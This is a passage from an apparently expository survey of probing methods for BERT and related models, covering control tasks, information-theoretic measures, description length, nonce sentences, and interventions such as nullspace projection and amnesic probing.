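English has phrases that repeat a noun around a preposition, like "door to door". Linguists call such a pattern a construction if it has a meaning that its words alone do not supply. In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025), Scivetti and Schneider trained probes to identify this construction. When they scrambled the words in "noun to noun" phrases, probes on layers 1 to 3 often still classified them as the construction, perhaps because the right words were present. Probes on later layers tended to be the most accurate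 at rejecting the scrambled phrases.

In *'Layer su Layer'*, Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026) extended this work to Italian. They trained a separate linear probe on every layer of four models: an Italian BERT, multilingual BERT, and one Italian and one multilingual relative of RoBERTa. Each probe took the vector at the preposition as input. In a second version, they replaced the preposition with [UNK], BERT's token for unknown words, so that the probe could not rely on the preposition itself.

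The first task was to tell real examples from phrases that only look similar, such as "donne su donne" in a passage about women who write for "women on women". Each probe was trained on 480 phrases and tested on 120, half of them real, and the results are averages over five splits. A noun never appeared with the same label in both training and test, so memorising nouns would not help a probe and could lead to wrong answers.

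Probes on all four models did well with either version of the vector. A control probe trained on random labels stayed near chance. A probe on FastText vectors, which are fixed for each word, did much better than chance. Probes on BERT beat it only from the middle layers onwards. Cutting the training set for the Italian BERT probe from 480 phrases to 60 made little difference.

The choice of lookalikes mattered more. Scores fell slightly when Gorzoni and colleagues trained the probes on only one kind of lookalike and tested them on all kinds. Probes trained only on accidental repetitions tended to classify other constructions as real examples. This suggests that they had learned to separate constructions from accidental repetitions, but not what distinguishes this construction from others.

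The second task was to choose among three meanings: succession ("day by day"), accumulation ("layer upon layer") and contact ("elbow to elbow"). Accumulation always has a plural noun, so Gorzoni and colleagues added a FastText baseline that used the inflected form of the noun. BERT beat this baseline only in its highest layers. In most errors, the probe confused succession with contact after the preposition "a", and some of these cases are unclear even to a reader. For example, the probe classified a travelling salesman's "door to door" as contact, when it was annotated as succession.

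The third test used two prepositions that were not in the probes' training data, "per" ("by") and "dopo" ("after"). Both baselines dropped sharply. With [UNK], accuracy rose through the layers to nearly 90%. With the preposition's own vector, accuracy was close to the baseline in the lowest layers, rose sharply between layers 4 and 8, and ended at about the same level as with [UNK].

Gorzoni and colleagues take this as evidence that the different prepositions share an abstract meaning. The test is weaker than it looks, because succession was the right answer for all 100 phrases, so a probe that always answered succession would score 100%. In training, accumulation occurred only with "su" and contact only with "a", while succession occurred with both. A probe could therefore have learned to answer succession whenever a preposition resembled neither "su" nor "a". The results with [UNK] make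 this less likely, but a test that included other meanings with new prepositions would show whether it happened. As Gorzoni and colleagues acknowledge, none of these scores shows that the models rely on the information.

### Narrative in fiction

In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) applied probing to literature. They divided the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* into 5,088 words and short phrases, and labelled each one as character, time, space, causality or "others". ChatGPT proposed the labels and the researchers checked them all. They trained a linear probe on 70% of the items, using only the final layer of BERT-base, and tested it on the rest. Because some labels were rare, they weighted errors on causality about 150 times as heavily as errors on "others" during training.

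The probe labelled 94% of the test items correctly. A control probe, trained in the same way on random vectors with the same variance as BERT's, labelled 47% correctly. The table gives the results for each label.

| Label | Test items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others | 1,071 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Character | 353 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Time | 54 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
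| Space | 41 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Causality | 8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The gap between 94% and 47% exaggerates what BERT contributes. Since 70.1% of the items are "others", always giving that answer would beat the random control by 23 points. The control also used a new random vector for every item, so "he" had a different vector each time and the probe could not learn that the word refers to a character. Vectors that do little more than identify words would be enough to beat this control.

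Word identity and part of speech may explain much of the score. Pronouns and proper nouns make up 79% of the character items. The 25 causality items come from only seven words, and 11 of the items are "for". Bei and colleagues note that their labelling rules tie the categories to parts of speech, and they leave a baseline that uses only parts of speech to future work. They also split the items randomly between training and test sets, so the same names, and often words from the same sentence, ended up in both.

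The result for "for" is more interesting, because the word is causal in some sentences and not in others, and the probe can only distinguish them by context. But the test set has only eight causal items, so a recall of 0.75 means the probe identified six. The labels are also inconsistent: "What an establishment it would be for one of them" is labelled causal, while "What a fine thing for our girls" is not. Unlike Gorzoni and colleagues, Bei and colleagues did not include a probe on fixed word vectors, which would have shown how much of the 94% depends on BERT.

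## How much of a probe's score comes from BERT

A probe can label parts of speech fairly well by memorising words, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) made a lookup table from training labels to measure how accurate memorisation alone would be. On English test text, the table gave the right part of speech for 86% of words and the right dependency label for 68% of linked pairs.

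Each layer of BERT adds to the vector it receives, so a word's vector usually still identifies the word. A probe with enough parameters and labelled examples can therefore memorise each word's usual label. A score of 97% could come from grammatical information that BERT computed from the context, from labels the probe memorised, or from both.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising. For parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag for all its occurrences. For example, "keys" might be tagged as an adverb and "lost" as a number. No language model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag during training, and it can only guess the tags of words missing from the training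 set.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM-based predecessor of BERT, so their figures show how probes behave but not what BERT contains. They also tested probes that find each word's parent in a dependency parse. For that control task, they again made a random choice for each word in the vocabulary, so that its parent is always the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

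| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Parent | Bilinear (no hidden layer) | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Parent | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

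The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones. It had about 1.07 million values to learn, against 46,000 for the linear probe, and the extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help. Choosing between probes is harder when the task is to predict parents, because the larger probe was 3.3 points more accurate but did slightly better on the control task than on the real one.

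The control score shows how well a probe could do by memorising. The linear probe can memorise 71% of random tags, but it did not necessarily rely on memory for 71% of the real ones. Selectivity therefore does not give the share of a score that comes from the representation.

The control score also depends on the vectors. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe scored 96.6% on real tags, slightly less than on the first layer. But its selectivity rose to 31.4, so its accuracy on random tags must have fallen to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if the second layer encodes parts of speech just as well.

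*Probing via Prompting* (2022) treats this dependence as a flaw in the method. Its own technique, which uses learned prompts, scored 74% on random tags, 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it would rank last among the methods compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. If the probe alone produced a control score, it should be able to learn the random tags from any representation.

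*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) later ran control tasks on BERT itself. It trained probes with hidden layers on BERT-base, and they were much less accurate on the control version of all five tasks than on the real one. Large probes therefore don't always have low selectivity, and researchers have to measure it for each task.

### Untrained networks and fixed word vectors

Researchers can also judge a score by keeping the real labels and replacing the vectors. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) trained probes on vectors from untrained LSTMs. When the probes had all the available labels, the best trained LSTMs beat the untrained ones by only a few percentage points. The paper suggests that the probes had memorised combinations of words and their tags. The trained LSTMs' advantage grew when the probes had fewer labels.

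Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained LSTM, and a linear probe on the output labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's trained second layer scored only 0.3 points higher. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained LSTM, so the probe on the trained layer probably relied less on recognising words.

A BERT with random weights can still preserve information about a text, so a probe can score above chance without using anything BERT learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged the vectors for each sentence. A simple probe for sentiment still did better than chance on these averages.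 The averages presumably reflect which words a sentence contains, so the probe can learn that some words go with bad reviews.

Training a probe on fixed word vectors such as FastText shows how well it can score with good information about each word but none about the word's context.

### The case for the strongest probe

The advice to use simple probes met a direct challenge from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define probing as measuring how much information a vector $R$ holds about a label $T$:

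$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector and can draw every possible conclusion from it. Nobody can calculate the second term directly, but a probe $q$ gives an upper limit. Its average loss on new examples, $H_q(T \mid R)$, equals the remaining uncertainty plus an error that is never negative, so

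$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

For English parts of speech, $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits, and the best probe tested on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore hold at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would have given a lower bound of only 3.11. Restricting a probe makes the estimate worse, so on this definition researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train.

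The next step uses the data-processing inequality, which states that no calculation on a piece of data can add information about anything else. Let $S$ be the sentence. Suppose that BERT never turns two different sentences into the same vectors, so that in principle someone could recover the sentence from them. Then

$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \geq I\left(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\right) = I(T;S)$$

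The first inequality holds because BERT calculates its vectors from the sentence, and the second because recovering the sentence from the vectors is another calculation. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all the quantities in it must be equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the text. The assumption that the sentence can be recovered is mild if vectors are exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision.

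A perfect probe would therefore teach researchers only about English, not about BERT. The same would be true of a perfect probe on an untrained network, as long as the network gave different sentences different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for syntax in BERT's vectors makes no sense under this definition, and that researchers should instead study how easily a probe can extract the information. They knew of almost no attempts to define this ease of extraction precisely.

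They trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best. For parts of speech, multilingual BERT gave more information than FastText in only five of 11 languages, and never by more than 9% of the total uncertainty. For dependency labels it did better in all 11, by at most 12%. In Turkish, the part-of-speech probe had a loss of 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with FastText, which implies that BERT gave less information. But a BERT vector can't contain less information than a FastText vector, because it also identifies the word, and the word determines the FastText vector. Even the best of 50 probes missed enough information to reverse the comparison, so these estimates depend on how easily a probe can extract the information.

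Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks, because giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity of words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, and makes a lookup table the ideal solution. Selectivity then favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also reject one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, in which the probe with 1,000 hidden units often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that the probe was combining clues by itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so it misrepresents the vectors less often.

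Some researchers subtract the information in a fixed word vector from the information in BERT's vector instead of using control tasks. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared the two methods and, as Belinkov (2021) reports in the review *Probing Classifiers*, found them almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the definition of information. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version if the reader can do unlimited work to break the code. Giving every sentence its own serial number would also preserve all the information in it. BERT's vectors are more useful than serial numbers because BERT has already done some of the processing needed to extract that information. They agree with Pimentel and colleagues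 that what matters is how easily the information can be extracted. Researchers had already proposed several ways to measure this in 2020.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In their online code, the sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and how to train it. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

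$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is a vector, $y_j$ its label, $t_i$ the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose 1,000 labels of four kinds are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 × 2 = 200 bits. If a probe trained on that block needs 0.5 bits per label for the second, and one retrained on the first two blocks needs 0.2 for the third, the total is 200 + 150 + 120 = 470 bits. On a control task, the probe might need 1.8 bits per label for the second block and 0.9 for the third, for a total of 200 + 540 + 540 = 1,280 bits. After training on all 1,000 labels, the two probes might be equally accurate, but the control task's code is longer because its probe needed more examples to learn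 the task.

Voita and Titov compared accuracy with code length on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, the probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, since a fixed vector can determine a word's random tag but not whether "love" is a noun in a given sentence. Yet encoding the real tags took 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the random ones. On the first layer above the word vectors, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. Across ten probes of different sizes and shapes on the word vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight cases, but the code was always shorter for the real ones.

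Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly. In identifying types of phrase, a probe scored 86.4% on ELMo's first layer and 77.6% on the same layer with random weights, but the code was nearly twice as long for the random version (1,081 kilobits against 570). Another version of the method counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and gives similar results. Description length still depends on the researcher's choices, including the kind of probe and, as Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object, which weights are assumed to take few bits to describe.

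### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argue that probes shouldn't be chosen for accuracy alone or simplicity alone. The most accurate probe is just a good part-of-speech tagger. With the simplest probes, the best representation is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the word's position and zeros everywhere else. It encodes only the word's identity, but a very simple probe can't use much more than that.

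They therefore train many probes of different complexity on each representation and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Plotting the accuracy of these probes against their complexity gives a curve, and the area under it is the representation's score. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorise its training set with shuffled labels.

When linear probes were used to identify parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, the baselines, FastText and one-hot vectors, beat multilingual BERT at every level of probe complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues blame the task, which a lookup table nearly solves, and recommend probing for whole dependency trees instead. On that task, BERT scored 0.57 in English, against 0.40 for FastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. In Marathi, where the probes had only about 3,000 labelled words to learn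 from, BERT scored slightly lower than FastText (0.25 against 0.27).

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) changes the definition of information itself. It borrows from cryptography, where researchers ask what an opponent with limited computing power can learn from a message. For a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones, the usable information in $R$ about a label $T$ is

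$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach with the vector, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest without it. If the family contains every possible function, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies. With a limited family, processing the vector can increase this difference, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not break the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Choosing a linear probe then means hypothesizing that the model stores the property in a linear form.

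Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this theory to fix a problem with subtracting baselines. Imagine a representation that encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words. A probe on it might score 40%, while one on fixed word vectors scores 90%, and subtraction gives −50. Yet a probe with both could reach 98%, so the representation clearly adds something. Conditional probing measures that addition:

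$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\, \phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\, \mathbf{0}])$$

Here $B$ is the fixed word vector, $\phi(X)$ is the vector under study, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a row of zeros that replaces $\phi(X)$. In the invented example, the result is 98 − 90 = 8 points.

Conditional probing changes some conclusions about layers. In RoBERTa-base, ordinary comparisons with a baseline suggest that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while what the network added from context remains. With this method, the differences between layers also shrank for dependency labels, but the results for named entities and sentiment did not change. In BERT too, a probe's falling accuracy towards the top of the network might only mean that words have become harder to identify.

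### Sentences with invented words

Even if a probe for syntax has not memorised its labels, it may rely on meaning. In "The guard lost the keys", a probe could link "lost" to "keys" because keys are things people lose. Maudslay and Cotterell tested for this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) by replacing words with invented ones such as "provicated". They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

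They took plausible English non-words from an existing collection, added regular endings by rule, and got 1,361 word forms. They swapped these into the test sentences of an English treebank wherever the part of speech and inflection matched. The correct parse and function words like "the" and "of" stayed the same. They trained the structural probe and the perceptron probe on ordinary sentences, then tested both on the original and altered test sentences. The perceptron probe learns the same kind of distance between words as the structural probe but trains directly on getting the tree right.

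With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT-large, GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large. BERT still beat FastText vectors with added position information by 20.4 points. The structural probe's score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree. One baseline for this score predicts the most common tree for each sentence length, whatever the words. BERT's lead over it fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did worse than a baseline that links neighbouring words.

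Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about what BERT knows, but they conclude that these probes use meaning and that their results should not be taken as evidence about syntax alone. The probes had learned from ordinary sentences, so the drop in their scores on nonsense sentences may be a weakness of the probes. A fairer test would also train them on nonsense, but there were too few invented words to do this. BERT's tokenizer also has to split most invented words into unfamiliar combinations of pieces, which could lower the scores for reasons unrelated to meaning.

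In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) made nonsense sentences from real words instead of invented ones. They replaced each content word with another that appears elsewhere in the same grammatical role, with rules for details such as "a" and "an", in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. Annotators judged 78% of a small English sample grammatical, compared with 36% for the method Gulordava and colleagues had used to make nonsense sentences. Probes on multilingual BERT kept most, but not all, of their accuracy on the new sentences. Arps and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe learns syntax separately from meaning. Together, the two studies suggest that meaning accounts for only part of a syntactic probe's score.

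### Trees without a trained probe

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, removed the question of what a probe learns by not training one. They measure how much each word affects BERT's prediction of every other word. To find the effect of "lost" on "keys", they mask "keys" and record the final vector at its position. They then mask "lost" as well and record the vector at "keys" again. The effect is the distance between the two vectors:

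$$f(x_i, x_j) = \left\| H(\mathbf{x} \setminus \{x_i\})_i - H(\mathbf{x} \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i \right\|$$

where $H(\cdot)_i$ is BERT's final vector at position $i$ and the backslash marks the words they mask. A sentence of ten one-token words needs 55 passes through BERT, ten with one word masked and 45 with two. The result is a grid of effects, and a standard parsing algorithm finds the tree with the largest total.

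On a treebank of 1,000 English sentences, trees from BERT-base had the right parent for 41.7% of words. Always choosing the next word as the parent scored 35.0%, and the same method on a BERT with random weights scored 10.2%. All three used the correct root of each sentence. Ignoring the direction of links raised BERT's score to 52.1% and the next-word baseline's to 39.9%. Some mismatches with the treebank came from different grammatical conventions. In "It closed on Sunday", the method made "on" the head of "on Sunday", as some grammars do, while the head in the treebank is "Sunday".

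These scores are far below the roughly 80% that the structural probe reached on newspaper text, though the test sentences differ. The comparison with random weights is much stronger evidence here than it would be for a probe, because Wu and colleagues' method had no labels to learn from. However, the result still depends on the parsing algorithm. The best one does not allow links to cross, which suits English, while one that allows crossing links scored only 33.2%, below the next-word baseline. The score also fell below that baseline, to 34.1%, when the researchers measured the change in the masked word's probability instead of the distance between vectors.

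### What a probing study needs now

Belinkov recommends that researchers report both a lower and an upper bound for a probe's score. The lower bound can come from a majority label, fixed word vectors or an untrained network, and the upper bound from people or a model trained for the task. Control tasks suit properties of words, but it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. For sentences, Belinkov suggests control datasets, in which every example used to train the model being probed has the same value of the property, so learning the property doesn't help the model. Researchers who make claims about how easily a probe can extract a property should also measure the probe's complexity.

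Later work has kept this approach, choosing controls that test other possible explanations for the score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a vector from one point in a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Vectors from earlier points help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, uses as a control the strongest classifier it can build from surface differences between the questions.

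*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, still presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for more, including measures of uncertainty and tests against several altered networks, such as ones with a single block reset or with training stopped early. None of these controls can show that a model uses the property being probed, so Belinkov advises an intervention to test that claim.

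## Removing or changing information to see whether BERT uses it

Even a perfect probe score cannot show that BERT uses a property, because networks also store information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks where a chosen property could not help, and probes still detected the property.

The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues took a large collection of sentence pairs and kept those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. They trained some copies of the networks on these pairs and others on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. Probes for tense did about as well on both sets of networks. For one LSTM, they scored 82.8% when tense was useless for the task and 82.9%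 when it could help, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject (78.8% against 79.5%) and of the object (75.5% against 76.1%).

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the LSTM started from random word vectors instead, probes for tense scored only 61% to 64%, but again it made little difference whether the training data contained both tenses. In a simpler test, networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller vectors kept less of this irrelevant information.

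None of these networks was a Transformer, and tense is useful for predicting hidden words, so researchers still have to test whether BERT itself uses the information that probes find in it.

### Projecting a property out

A common way to remove a property from BERT's vectors is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* to stop classifiers from relying on gender. It has four steps:

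1. Collect vectors from one layer and label each of them with the property.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels.
3. Subtract from every vector the part that lies along the classifier's direction, so that the classifier gives all of them the same score.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always giving the most common label.

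With two labels, each round removes one direction $\theta$. The altered vector is

$$r' = r - \frac{\theta \cdot r}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\, \theta$$

Suppose that BERT's vectors had only two numbers, and that a classifier with $\theta = (3, 4)$ called a noun with vector $r$ singular if $\theta \cdot r$ was positive. If "key" is at (2, 1), its score is 10, and if "keys" is at (−1, −1), its score is −7. The squared length of $\theta$ is 25, so the projection moves "key" to (2, 1) − 10/25 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6) and "keys" to (−1, −1) + 7/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.16, 0.12), which gives both a score of zero.

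The two nouns still lie on opposite sides of the origin, so a second classifier could tell them apart. Projecting out that classifier's direction as well would leave every word at (0, 0). With BERT's 768 dimensions, far more would remain, but each round still removes a direction that may also have held other information.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried the method on fixed word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, because the method removes only what linear classifiers can find.

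### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this procedure to test what information BERT-base needs to predict words. They removed a property from the vectors of the last layer, let BERT predict words from what remained, and measured how often it still ranked the right word first. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table gives the results for masked words. With no information removed, BERT correctly predicted 57.0% of these words in the text used for the first three properties and 57.7% in the text used for the others.

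| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2% | 11.4% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 78.3% | 13.2% | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 84.4% | 31.8% | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Named entity | 90.7% | 86.1% | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
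| Start of phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of phrase | 83.2% | 58.5% | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The result for dependency labels doesn't show whether BERT uses them, because removing 820 directions from a vector of 768 numbers leaves nothing. The result for coarse part of speech is much clearer. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy by about 24 points, while removing 240 random directions lowered it by about two.

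Phrase boundaries are the best example of information that BERT encodes in its last layer but does not use there. A probe found the starts of phrases far more accurately than always guessing the most common label would. Yet removing this information from the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy by less than a point when the words were masked, and raised it slightly when they were visible. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT had already used the boundaries in earlier layers, and removing them from the middle layers did somewhat more harm.

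For visible words, they also compared probe accuracy for each of the six properties with the damage caused by removing that property. The rank correlation was close to zero (p = 0.87). With only six properties, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 or more to be statistically significant, so the individual cases are stronger evidence than this figure.

In a second control, Elazar and colleagues put the correct labels back by attaching 32 extra numbers to each altered vector to identify its label, then retraining the last step. If the projection had removed only the property, this should restore BERT's accuracy. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%. This recovery does not prove that the projection removed nothing else, because the labels gave BERT information about the hidden word that it would otherwise have had to predict. With dependency labels,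 accuracy recovered only to 20.5%.

Removing part-of-speech information affected some kinds of words much more than others. BERT's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". The reason may be that BERT uses part of speech to decide that a grammatical word belongs in the gap, which leaves few candidates.

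For visible words, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points, although Tenney and colleagues' probes had placed part of speech early in the network. For masked words, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12.

### Removing grammatical number

Lasri and colleagues applied nullspace projection to subject-verb agreement, which depends mainly on grammatical number, whereas predicting words in general depends on many properties at once. Removing number from the subject noun's vector lowered BERT's accuracy in choosing the verb form, but only in layers up to 8. Removing it from the vector at [MASK] lowered accuracy only after layer 9. This pattern would be expected if BERT moves information about number from the noun to the gap in the earlier layers and then uses it there.

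The researchers also swapped the projections, applying the one learned from verbs to the noun and the one learned from nouns to [MASK]. Removing these directions did no harm, so the original projections are unlikely to have lowered accuracy merely by damaging the vectors. BERT must encode number differently in nouns and verbs.

A probe trained on nouns and verbs together recovered grammatical number almost perfectly from both. But removing the probe's directions at [MASK] had little effect on the verb BERT chose, so BERT was not relying on them to fill the gap.

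### Changing information instead of removing it

Removing information can only make BERT worse in ways that are hard to predict. If researchers change the information instead, they can predict which word should become more probable. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues did this in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), using sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". The verb should be "is", because the gap lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT treated the gap as part of that clause, it should become more likely to predict "are".

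They first used nullspace projection to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the training sentences were in the past tense, where most verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, to keep information about number out of these directions. Their method, AlterRep, then sets the value along each direction instead of deleting it:

$$h^{\pm} = h_N \pm \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{8} |w_k \cdot h|\, w_k$$

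Here $h$ is the vector at [MASK], $h_N$ is what remains of $h$ after projecting out the eight directions $w_k$ (each of length one), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. All eight classifiers classify the gap as inside the clause when the sign is plus and outside it when the sign is minus.

Ravfogel and colleagues measured the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are", which averaged 8% before the edits. Edits that placed the gap inside the clause raised this share by up to 14 points, in layer 7 of BERT-base. Edits that placed the gap outside the clause lowered it by at most two points, since there was little room for improvement. In the sentences that BERT had got wrong, they lowered it by up to 16 points.

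The edits had no significant effect where they should make no grammatical difference, as in sentences without a relative clause or with two nouns of the same number. Edits along eight random directions did not produce the pattern either. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent the different types in partly the same way. Only edits in layers 5 to 8 had the expected effect, although probes detected relative clauses accurately in every layer.

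Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited whole parse trees. They gave a version of BERT-large ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling". If she saw both of them, the verb is "were", and if "the dog" begins a new clause, it is "was". Starting from BERT's own vectors $z$, they used a trained structural probe $f$ and repeated the step

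$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\, \nabla_z L(f(z), T)$$

where $T$ is the tree for one of the two readings, $L$ measures the probe's error on that tree, and $\eta$ is the step size. This changes the vectors, while the probe and BERT stay fixed. They stopped when the error no longer fell and passed the new vectors through the remaining layers.

When the probe for distances in the tree had three layers, the edits shifted BERT's predictions as expected. From layer 4 to layer 21, vectors edited to fit the plural reading made plural verbs more probable than vectors edited to fit the singular reading did. In "When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran", edits towards one reading made adverbs such as "suddenly" more probable, and edits towards the other made words such as "she" more probable. The comparison is fairly convincing because the same procedure produced both edits, so general damage to the vectors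 should have affected both readings alike.

Edits based on a linear distance probe had weaker effects. Edits based on a depth probe, which predicts how far each word is from the top of the tree, had no consistent effect, although that probe also scored well on ordinary text. The usual preference for simple probes is therefore not enough to decide which probe to use for an intervention.

Tucker and colleagues also tested a BERT model trained further to answer questions, such as who had the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". Their probes accurately recovered syntax from the model's vectors, and editing those vectors changed the syntax trees that the probes produced, but the model's answers did not change consistently. They suggest that this model may not use the syntax its vectors contain, though they accept that the result does not prove this.

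### Removing more than the property

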